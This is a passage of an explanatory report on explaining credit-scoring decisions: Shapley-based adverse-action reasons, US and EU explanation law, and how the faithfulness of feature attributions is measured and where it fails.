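1. Take the model's estimate p of the probability that the applicant will default, and convert it to *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)). Many credit models are simpler on this scale.
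2. Choose a reference applicant whom the bank would approve.
3. Put closely related features into groups, such as all the measures of late payment.
4. Calculate each group's Baseline Shapley value, switching whole groups instead of single features from the reference's values to the applicant's.
5. Give the groups with the largest values as the principal reasons.

Nair and colleagues tried grouping related features on a neural network that they had trained on 50,000 simulated credit-card customers with ten features each. They refused anyone whose estimated probability of default was above 25%. One refused applicant had a probability of 86%. Before grouping, her two largest contributions were the number of accounts at least 30 days late (31% of the difference) and the amount past due (29%), so a letter giving two reasons would have mentioned only late payments. After grouping, late payments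 accounted for 76% and the age of her credit history for 30%, so the letter would tell her about two different problems. (The two total more than 100% because her balances worked slightly in her favour.)

A lender has to group features before calculating their scores. For the same applicant, the three separate scores for late payments add up to 4.55, but switching the three features together gives 4.48. The difference is larger for her two measures of balance, whose separate scores add up to −0.17, compared with −0.33 when they are switched together. According to *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), a lender also cannot in general get group scores by adding up the output of TreeSHAP. Grouping correlated features also avoids some of the impossible combinations of values they can cause.

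The choice of reference matters more. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly use a reference with values at or near the maximum for each feature. They think percentiles, such as the median, would be more reasonable. Their example uses the 75th percentile of each feature. This reference applicant had a 1.6% probability of default, far below the 25% limit. Another refused applicant had a probability of 29.4%, just above the limit.

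| | Probability of default | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant | 1.6% | −4.12 |
| Limit for approval | 25% | −1.10 |
| Refused applicant | 29.4% | −0.88 |

The procedure divides up a difference of 3.24 between the applicant and an unusually good one, but she missed approval by only 0.22. About 93% of the difference therefore lies beyond the approval limit. The two largest reasons, the age of her credit history and her recent inquiries, may well matter near the limit too, but the calculation doesn't establish this.

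Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the passing score, since the applicant needs to know where she fell short of qualifying. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows this because it works with any reference. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* describes one way to do it, which is to compare each refused applicant with 50 real applicants who scored just above the passing score and average the results. With six groups of features, each comparison takes 2⁶ = 64 runs of the model, so one letter takes about 3,200 runs.

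Even then, the lender has to decide which 50 people to use. They could represent the whole band or be the people most similar to the applicant, and the mathematics of Shapley values doesn't favour either choice. The band also moves when the lender recalibrates its scores, so the reasons given to an applicant could change even if her file and the features the model uses stay the same.

Some models are hard to explain under any of these choices. Nair and colleagues want lenders to constrain a model so that, for example, more late payments never reduce the estimated risk. Without that constraint, a lender might have to tell an applicant that she had too few late payments. Nair and colleagues also object to models whose output changes in steps, such as decision trees, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of a step can get very different estimates. They concede that the steps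 may be small when a model combines many trees.

### Two factors that count only together

Shanklin and colleagues use a small example to show what ranking by Shapley value can miss. An applicant has four problems on her record. A short credit history and high utilisation (using a large share of her credit limits) add a combined 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is on the record. Her log-odds are therefore 9.5 higher than those of an applicant with none of these problems.

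History and utilisation split their joint effect of 4. Whichever the calculation adds first contributes nothing and the other contributes 4, so each averages 2. A letter with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either history or utilisation alone would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the lender had the wrong figure for utilisation, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

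The original example has no cut-off, but adding one makes the consequence clearer. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose log-odds are more than 6 above the reference.

| Correction | Shapley value | Log-odds afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.5 | Refuse |
| Late payments only | 3 | 6.5 | Refuse |
| Inquiries only | 2.5 | 7 | Refuse |
| History only | 2 | 5.5 | Approve |
| Utilisation only | 2 | 5.5 | Approve |
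| Late payments and inquiries | | 4 | Approve |

The letter is of some use, because an applicant who corrected both factors it lists would get the loan. But it leaves out her card balances and the length of her credit history, and correcting either one would have been enough. She can only lengthen her credit history by waiting, so paying down her cards is probably the best advice available.

Factors can't always be ranked by what happens when the applicant corrects each one alone. Shanklin and colleagues show that this method fails in the opposite case, where the penalty of 4 applies if *either* history or utilisation is bad. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors would score zero, although together they cause the penalty.

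The Shapley values in this second case are again 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so two lenders with these two models would send identical letters. With the same cut-off of 6, correcting utilisation alone would get the applicant a loan from the first lender but would leave her log-odds at 9.5 with the second. No ranking based on those four numbers can distinguish the two situations.

A lender could avoid the problem by listing all the factors, at least when there are only four. It could also rerun the model four times, correcting one factor each time, and tell the applicant about any correction that would have reversed the decision. If none did, it could try the six pairs. These runs take little compute, but the lender would have to interpret "principal reason" to include any factor whose correction would have changed the outcome, even one with a small share of the total.

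### What US law requires

*Regulation B* implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress amended in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons for their decisions. Shanklin and colleagues identify two main purposes for this requirement, which are to discourage lenders from discriminating and to help applicants improve their finances or correct mistakes.

The official interpretation does require that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. A bank that refused Dana because of her inquiries therefore could not write "insufficient income" to soften the refusal.

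This doesn't settle the four-factor example, though. The letter that names late payments and inquiries accurately describes two factors the model scored. Whether it unlawfully omits utilisation depends on what makes a reason "principal", and the interpretation doesn't specify how to divide a joint effect.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular stating that lenders had to give accurate reasons even if they used complex algorithms. It issued another circular on these notices in 2023, then withdrew both in 2025 along with much of its other guidance. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the withdrawal did not affect the duty, which comes from the statute and the regulation.

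The Bureau then amended Regulation B itself in a rule of April 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary of the rule, lists three changes, which took effect on 21 July. The rule removes the *effects test*, under which a practice could count as discriminatory because of its results rather than its intent. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for particular groups. The duty to give reasons and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic remain.

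The change limits what an accurate letter can achieve. In the earlier example, the model scores people by district, which coincides exactly with ethnic group. A letter that gives the district as the reason would be faithful to the model and might alert an applicant to the pattern, but Regulation B no longer contains the test meant for such patterns. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from a consumer-law centre, argues that the rule "guts" the Bureau's enforcement of fair lending.

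### The right to an explanation in the EU

Under EU law, the explanation starts from the person's data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets someone subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

In that case, an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. An Austrian court asked an expert what the firm would need to disclose. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value the firm had assigned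 to each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the other information.

Instead of adopting that list, the Court of Justice held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. Dana's bank could perhaps send her its one-line formula with her own figures filled in, but the parameters of a neural network would clearly not be enough. The Court suggested that the Austrian court might accept an account of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and goes well beyond the bare list of factors that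 is enough in the United States.

The word "actually" means that the explanation must describe the model accurately. If the assessment firm's real profiling produced a different result from the "equal weighting" it described, the firm has to explain the difference. But the customer has no general right to the material she would need to check the explanation herself. If a company says the material contains trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see. A country can't have a blanket exemption for trade secrets, like the one Austrian law generally applied.

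The EU's AI Act adds a second right, which applies even if the decision wasn't solely automated. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from the high-risk AI systems in Annex III of the Act (with one category excepted), including credit scoring systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. If a loan officer had refused Dana after looking at her score, the explanation would have to cover both the score's role and the officer's decision.

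Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, takes this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply whenever the GDPR right does. Unlike Regulation B, Article 86 doesn't expressly require accuracy. BEUC argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" in the GDPR should also apply to the AI Act, which uses the same word. That is plausible, because a description of the wrong procedure could hardly explain a decision meaningfully, but the Court has so far interpreted only the GDPR. BEUC wants official guidelines on this question.

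Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but those rules are in Chapter III of the Act and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, the postponed part includes the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, as *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from FPF, a privacy think tank, points out. A bank could argue that nothing counts as a high-risk system until those rules apply. An applicant could reply that Annex III already exists and that the legislators left Article 86 out of the postponement.

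A bank that already uses its model could also argue that the Act doesn't apply to it. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of most high-risk systems in use before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly after that date. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) If the bank kept its scoring formula unchanged, Dana might have no claim under Article 86 even in 2028, and would have to rely on the GDPR.

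## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful, and how is it measured?

The US and EU rules on credit decisions require accurate explanations, but they don't set out a test of accuracy. Such a test is hard to design because nobody has a correct explanation to check others against.

### Why human judgement can't test it

Jacovi and Goldberg rule out testing faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct answers to compare explanations with. A faithful explanation must also account for the model's mistakes, and people's ideas about good reasons are a poor guide to why those happen.

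The survey *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes two extremes. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would explain nothing. If a developer instead asked people which features they would use and presented their answers as the model's reasons, the explanation would be very convincing but have nothing to do with the model. It is also hard to tell whether an odd explanation is faithful. If an explanation of a film-review classifier highlights "the" and "a" instead of "great", the explanation may be wrong, or the model may really rely on those words.

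DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) measure plausibility and faithfulness separately in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. They treat agreement between a model's chosen passages and the marked ones as a measure of plausibility only. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that the passages people mark don't necessarily score well on the faithfulness measures, so a method that imitates people could score lower on faithfulness.

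Explanations can help people make better decisions without being faithful, so checking for better decisions doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations more and make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent the model.

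Researchers instead test for consequences they expect a faithful explanation to have. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to three assumptions. The first two counterexamples below come from Lyu and colleagues.

| Assumption | Evidence against an explanation method | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way | It explains two models with identical outputs differently | Two sorting programs can produce the same list by different procedures |
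| A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons in the same way | It explains two nearly identical inputs differently | A network could recognise one photograph of a cat by its body and a similar one by its ears |
| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently | Removing the "important" parts barely changes the output | Two features may count only together |

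A method can also pass the second test without explaining anything. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that a method is most stable when it gives every input the same scores.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail such tests in some cases, because an explanation loses information by simplifying the model. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs, instead of whether it is faithful.

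### Removing the features an explanation names

Most numerical measures rely on the third assumption. Suppose an explanation names a set of features, R. DeYoung and colleagues use two measures, where f is the model's probability for the class it originally predicted:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R only)

High comprehensiveness is good, because it means the output falls when the named features are removed. Sufficiency, despite its name, is better when low, because it measures how much the output falls when the model is given only R.

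Two tiny models show how differently these measures can behave. The OR model outputs 1 if at least one of its two features is 1, and the AND model outputs 1 only if both are. At (1, 1) both models output 1. Removing a feature sets it to 0. Suppose the explanation names x₁ alone:

| Model | Output without x₁ | Comprehensiveness | Output with x₁ only | Sufficiency | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
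| OR | 1 | 0 (worst) | 1 | 0 (best) | ½ and ½ |
| AND | 0 | 1 (best) | 0 | 1 (worst) | ½ and ½ |

x₁ is sufficient but not necessary for the output in the OR model, and necessary but not sufficient in the AND model. The Shapley values are the same because they average over both orders in which the features can be added. In the OR model, the first feature added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, while the AND model reverses this. The two lenders in the earlier credit example, who would send identical letters, differ in the same way.

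An explanation that names both features gets the best score on both measures in both models, and one that names the whole input usually does too. A fair comparison therefore requires explanations of the same length. Shanklin and colleagues note that DeYoung and colleagues also average their measures over several lengths, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%.

### Measuring a full set of scores

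Attribution methods usually give every feature a score, and an evaluator can test the resulting ranking by removing features in order. *RISE* (2018) proposed two such tests for images. The *deletion* test removes pixels from the highest-scoring down and plots the model's probability against the fraction removed. A good ranking makes the probability drop quickly, so a small area under the curve is better. If Sₖ is the set of the k highest-scoring features out of d:

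deletion area = (1/d) × [½f(x) + f(x without S₁) + … + f(x without S_{d−1}) + ½f(nothing)]

The *insertion* test starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better:

insertion area = (1/d) × [½f(nothing) + f(S₁ only) + … + f(S_{d−1} only) + ½f(x)]

*Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) describes deletion as a test of whether the highlighted pixels are necessary and insertion as a test of whether they are sufficient.

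Both tests use only the order of the scores. To check their values, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) define a *faithfulness correlation* in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. They take many subsets S of a fixed size, set the features in each to a baseline, and correlate the predicted change with the actual one:

faithfulness correlation = corr over S of [ sum of φᵢ for i in S, f(x) − f(x with S at baseline) ]

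For Dana, changing one feature at a time gives a perfect correlation of 1, because her contributions of −10, −30 and −20 are exactly the changes in her score. But the correlation would still be 1 if the bank doubled all three contributions, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

*Infidelity*, from Yeh and colleagues, would detect the doubling. The evaluator chooses a distribution of changes I to the input and averages the squared error of the explanation's predictions:

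infidelity = E[ (I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here φ contains scores per unit of change. Dana's scores are the 1, −2 and −10 in the formula, and their infidelity is zero for any choice of I. If the scores were doubled, they would be wrong by 10, 30 and 20 points when one feature at a time moves to the average, so their infidelity would be (100 + 900 + 400)/3, or about 467.

For models with interactions, the choice of I affects which explanation has the lowest infidelity. Yeh and colleagues prove that occlusion scores minimise infidelity if I removes one feature at a time, gradients do if I is a tiny change to one feature, and Shapley values do if I removes sets of features with the weights used in Kernel SHAP. (The occlusion and Shapley scores here are totals, obtained by multiplying the per-unit scores by the feature values.) In the OR model, removing either feature alone changes nothing,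 so on single removals scores of 0 and 0 are perfect and the Shapley values have an infidelity of ¼. Removing both features lowers the output by 1, which equals the sum of the Shapley values but not the sum of the zeros.

Evaluating occlusion with single removals therefore compares the method with itself. Lyu and colleagues make the same objection to removal tests in general, because these tests use one kind of explanation as the ground truth for judging the others.

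Some explanations, such as a rule or LIME's linear formula, can make predictions of their own. Subhash and colleagues define faithfulness for these as how closely the explanation's predictions match the model's over a chosen set of inputs.

### Different measures, different winners

Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features to show that measures can contradict each other. With all four features present, it outputs 20. With one or none, it outputs 0. The other outputs that matter are:

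| Features present | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 8 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Shanklin and colleagues compare three explanations of the output of 20, labelled A, B and C here. Infidelity and correlation are based on removing one feature at a time, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each explanation's top two features. Shanklin and colleagues report infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and the remaining columns are calculated from the same outputs.

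| Explanation | Scores | Infidelity (low is good) | Correlation (high) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) | Deletion area (low) | Insertion area (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 14 | 6 | 7.5 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | −0.10 | 13 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | −0.36 | 14 | 19 | 7.25 | 8.25 |

Each explanation is the best on at least one measure. A exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features alone produce an output of only 1, so it comes last on sufficiency. C is worst on infidelity but best on comprehensiveness, because removing features 3 and 4 together leaves an output of only 1.

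Shanklin and colleagues account for these reversals by splitting each measure into three choices: which altered inputs x′ to compare with the original, what test to apply to each comparison, and how to combine the results. They call the general form a *faithfulness functional*:

faithfulness of explanation e = A over x′ drawn from ν of [ ℓ(f(x), f(x′), e) ]

Here ν is the set of weighted comparisons, ℓ is the test and A is the aggregation method. The explanation can also determine the comparisons, for example by choosing which features to remove. The paper rebuilds eight published measures this way. The table shows the six described above, with signs reversed where necessary so that higher is always better.

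| Measure | Altered inputs x′ | Test | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without R | f(x) − f(x′) | None (one comparison) |
| Sufficiency | R only | f(x′) − f(x) | None (one comparison) |
| Deletion | The input without the top k features, for each k | −f(x′) | Weighted average |
| Insertion | The top k features only, for each k | f(x′) | Weighted average |
| Infidelity | The input after a change I | −(predicted change − actual change)² | Average |
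| Faithfulness correlation | The input with a random subset at baseline | Pairs the predicted and actual changes | Correlation |

### Is one of the measures correct?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the faithfulness requirement is incomplete. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of features or scores doesn't specify one. The right measure therefore depends on what people use the explanation to assert, so faithfulness isn't a single quantity that these measures estimate with varying error.

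The measures disagree on the AND, OR and four-feature examples even though every output is exact. Better measurement therefore can't bring the readings closer together, as it should if the thermometer view were correct. The view does fit some smaller differences. For instance, Bhatt and colleagues can test only a sample of the possible subsets, so two runs of their measure may give different results, and a larger sample would reduce the gap.

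The explanation "x₁" could mean either of two things. It could mean that x₁ was enough for the output, which is true of the OR model but not the AND model, or that the output would have been 0 without x₁, which is true of the AND model but not the OR model. Each statement has a measure that tests it, and there is no obvious reason to call only one of them an explanation. The arithmetic doesn't rule out the view that only one measure captures faithfulness, but someone who holds that view would have to decide whether "x₁" is a good explanation of the OR model, and the answer depends on which meaning they choose.

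Reducing Dana's debt payments from 45% to the average of 30% would raise her score from 520 to 550, above the cut-off of 540, so her refusal depended on her debt. But an otherwise average applicant with Dana's debt would also score 550 and get the loan, so her debt alone was not enough for a refusal. If the bank writes to tell Dana what to correct, the reason it gives should pass a test like comprehensiveness. A rule about whom the bank always refuses should pass a test of sufficiency, which "debt payments of 45%" would fail.

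Shanklin and colleagues' conclusion holds up in these cases, though the purpose of an explanation doesn't settle every choice, such as how a credit notice should rank factors that act jointly. Their finding that the measures share one standard of accuracy is also partly a result of the framework, which includes only measures based on a fixed model's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, however, refers to the model's reasoning process. If two networks always gave the same outputs but computed them in quite different ways, a set of scores would get the same results on all eight measures for both networks.

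A developer could also abuse the freedom to choose a measure by waiting for the results and then advertising whichever of A, B or C it preferred as the most faithful explanation. Lyu and colleagues recommend defining faithfulness before the evaluation begins and stating the assumptions behind the definition, which would make this harder.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Every removal test runs the model on an incomplete input, such as a sentence with half its words missing or a photograph with many patches greyed out, and the training data may have contained nothing like it. If the output changes, the missing parts may have mattered, or the altered input may have been too unusual. Shapley values have the same problem when their calculation combines feature values that no real applicant could have.

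Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of the effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used ResNet-50, a common image classifier, which had 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New models trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Training on altered images therefore recovered about five-sixths of the lost accuracy, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the images.

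*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion partly because deletion starts from a real photograph, while insertion starts from a black image. This is an advantage only in the early steps, since a complete deletion curve also ends at a blank image.

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as the solution, in a test called *ROAR* (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Use the attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
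2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered images, and average the accuracy of five of them.
4. Repeat for different shares, from 10% to 90%, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels. The more the accuracy falls, the better the method.

They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. They deliberately used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the four informative features.

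The main objection to ROAR, which Lyu and colleagues raise and Hooker and colleagues partly concede, is that the retrained model isn't the model that needed explaining. In the artificial data, the 12 uninformative features share noise with the other four, so the original model can use them to cancel that noise, like the suppressor variable described earlier. If it does, removing them would harm it. ROAR shows that a new model can do without them, which is a fact about the data rather than the original model.

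The problem is clearest with duplicates. The earlier model f = x₁ uses only x₁, even when x₂ is always an exact copy of it, so an explanation that names x₁ is right and one that names x₂ is wrong. If an evaluator removes either feature and retrains, the new model can use the other and lose no accuracy, so both explanations get the same result. Hooker and colleagues suggest testing several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply when the last copy is removed. That would show that the pair matters, but not which of the two the original model used.

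Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels very likely mattered to the original model. This is reasonable, because the new model could have learned to use the remaining pixels instead, yet accuracy still fell. A good result on ROAR is therefore more informative than a bad one.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that retraining can also introduce a new clue: the positions of the missing pixels. If a method picked out exactly the pixels that show a bird, removing them would leave a bird-shaped hole. The new model could recognise the bird from the hole, so the method would score poorly even though it found the right pixels.

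ROAR also evaluates a method across a whole dataset. It can't establish whether the explanation in one person's letter is faithful.

### Agreement and validity

A developer can avoid the mismatch between the tested model and the one in use by preparing the model for removal tests during its original training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from the company Guide Labs. They call an attribution faithful, for a stated set of interventions and a tolerance ξ, if it meets two conditions:

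- Agreement: |actual change in the output − change predicted from the scores| ≤ ξ
- Validity: the interventions belong to a kind that the model's training covered.

Their model, Steerling-8B, learned to fill in masked tokens in texts that had anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked. Replacing a token with the mask therefore gives the model the kind of input it was trained on. This meets the validity condition without a second model, but the developer has to plan for it. An existing model without such training would need further training, which would change the model.

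Training with masks probably also changes what removing a word measures. A model that has learned to fill gaps will use the remaining words to compensate for a missing one, much as the conditional value function infers an unknown feature from the known ones. Masking a word that is easy to guess from the rest of the sentence may therefore have little effect, even if the model uses that word when it is present.

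The agreement condition is stricter than infidelity because it requires every prediction to fall within the tolerance, while infidelity averages the errors. Suppose the permitted interventions on the AND model are removing either feature or both, and the predicted change is the sum of the removed features' scores. Each of the three interventions lowers the output by 1. Scores of 1 and 1 are exact for single removals but predict a drop of 2 when both features are removed. The scores with the smallest maximum error are ⅔ and ⅔, which are off by ⅓ for every intervention. For the OR model they are ⅓ and ⅓, with the same error. Unlike the Shapley values, these scores distinguish the two models. But no pair of scores can meet a tolerance below ⅓ for either model, because adding separate scores can't reproduce an effect that depends on the features jointly.

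## How faithful are input attributions?

The main attribution methods are exact for a formula as simple as the bank's, but since 2018 researchers have found many ways in which popular methods fail on neural networks. Most of these failures concern one particular use of the scores or another, so they are not all evidence against the same claim.

### Early tests on image classifiers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. This destroys the network's ability to classify, so a map that explains its decisions should change a great deal. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Maps from *guided backpropagation*, which discards negative signals as it passes the gradient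 back, barely changed. They had looked convincing because they mostly traced edges, and they still outlined the object in the photograph after the weights were randomized.

Passing this test proves little, since scores that depend on the weights in some arbitrary way would pass too. Hooker and colleagues' ROAR test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels and retrains the network, is more demanding. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better on it than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps from many noisy copies of a photograph, did better. The bad results show that a retrained network could do without the chosen pixels, but the original network may still have used them.

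In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues planted faults in models so that they knew what a good explanation should reveal. Attributions could expose a classifier that relied on the background of its photographs, but they were not a reliable way to find mislabelled training examples. People who were given attributions still judged whether a model was defective mainly by its predictions. A 2022 follow-up found that the methods were mostly ineffective when users didn't know which fault to look for, as is usual when auditing a new model. The methods did especially badly on faults that are hard to see, such as a blurred background, and they sometimes pointed to a planted clue that the model didn't use.

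Later work suggests that faithfulness depends on how developers train the network as well as on the attribution method. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) compared networks trained in the usual way with networks that learn to place images of the same class close together. Maps based on Grad-CAM tended to be more faithful for the second kind, and changed less when the image changed slightly. But they also differed less between classes. The maps for "cat" and "dog" would look more alike, which makes them less useful for explaining why the network chose one over the other.

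### Methods that disagree, and models that differ

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applied four attribution methods to one patient whom a neural network had classified as diabetic. Plain gradients gave most weight to a measure of family history, while SHAP gave most to blood glucose. The patient's body mass index of 31.3 counted towards diabetes according to LIME and Integrated Gradients, but against it according to SHAP.

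Krishna and colleagues named this the "disagreement problem" in an earlier study of six methods. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Low correlation doesn't prove that any method is wrong, as the diabetes example shows. If the average patient in the data has a body mass index slightly above 31.3, this patient's value lowers the predicted risk compared with the average and raises it compared with zero. Both scores would then be right, but a doctor who saw only one could easily misread it.

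In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (May 2026), Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues tried to rank three methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and *feature ablation*, which is occlusion with each feature's average as the baseline. They used 32 datasets and three types of model: logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They grouped the results by model accuracy. The table gives the range of the group averages for cases that all three models got right, with the sign of the faithfulness score reversed so that higher is better.

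| Measure | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: do the scores match the change in output when features change? (high is good) | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity: how fast does the output fall when the top features go first? (low is good) | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity: how much does the explanation change when the input changes slightly? (low is good) | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

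Feature ablation does much better than the other two methods on the measure in the first row, but Pereira and colleagues point out that this measure works much like feature ablation itself. The three methods are almost level on selectivity, which is also meant to measure faithfulness. LIME has the lowest faithfulness but is much more stable than Kernel SHAP.

Some of these differences probably come from the settings. Kernel SHAP used 200 altered copies of each input, while the datasets averaged 93 features and one had 1,776. With so few copies, its scores may vary between runs on the same input. LIME used a very narrow neighbourhood, and Pereira and colleagues suspect that this hurt its results. The table is therefore better evidence of how the methods perform at typical software settings than of which method is best in principle. Pereira and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy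 had little to do with the quality of its explanations, so a high accuracy figure on a model card is no reason to trust the attributions beside it.

Even with a single attribution method, two equally good models can get different explanations. *Signal or noise?* looks at networks that classify electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The networks were trained on the same data, differed only in the random numbers used in training, and all performed well. The correlation between their attribution maps averaged 0.52. It was 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the recording should matter.

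The paper contrasts this with implementation invariance, the axiom that models with identical outputs should get identical scores, but the axiom doesn't apply here because networks with similar accuracy don't have identical outputs. The maps may differ because the networks use different parts of the recording, in which case each map could be faithful to its own network. Even then, a researcher couldn't use one map to learn which part of a heartbeat indicates disease, and a developer who retrains a model can't assume that earlier explanations still hold.

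### What the impossibility theorem proves

The best-known theoretical result against attribution methods is in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024). It concerns methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

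Suppose the bank replaces the income part of its formula with a curve and keeps the rest the same. The table shows three possible curves. Dana earns 40,000 dollars and the average applicant earns 50,000.

| Curve | Points per extra $1,000, from $35,000 to $45,000 | Points per extra $1,000, from $45,000 to $50,000 | Income's contribution to Dana's score | Effect of earning $3,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
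| A | +1 | +1 | −10 | +3 |
| B | −1 | +3 | −10 | −3 |
| C | +1 | +5 | −30 | +3 |

Linearity means that income's contribution depends only on its own curve, and completeness means that the contribution must equal the difference between the curve at 40,000 dollars and at 50,000. Every complete and linear method therefore gives A and B the same contribution, although a small raise would help Dana under A and hurt her under B. A and C have the same effect near her income but get different contributions. This is because the contribution depends on how the curve changes between her income and the baseline, but Dana is asking only about the curve near her income.

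The theorem generalises this example under two conditions:

- The feature can vary over a range around the person's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about.
- The possible models include ones that combine any chosen behaviour near the person with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

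Now suppose that someone sees only the attribution and has to decide which of two behaviours the model has near that person, such as rising or falling. Let *sensitivity* and *specificity* be the probabilities of a correct answer for each of the two behaviours, in the worst case over all the possible models. The theorem states that:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

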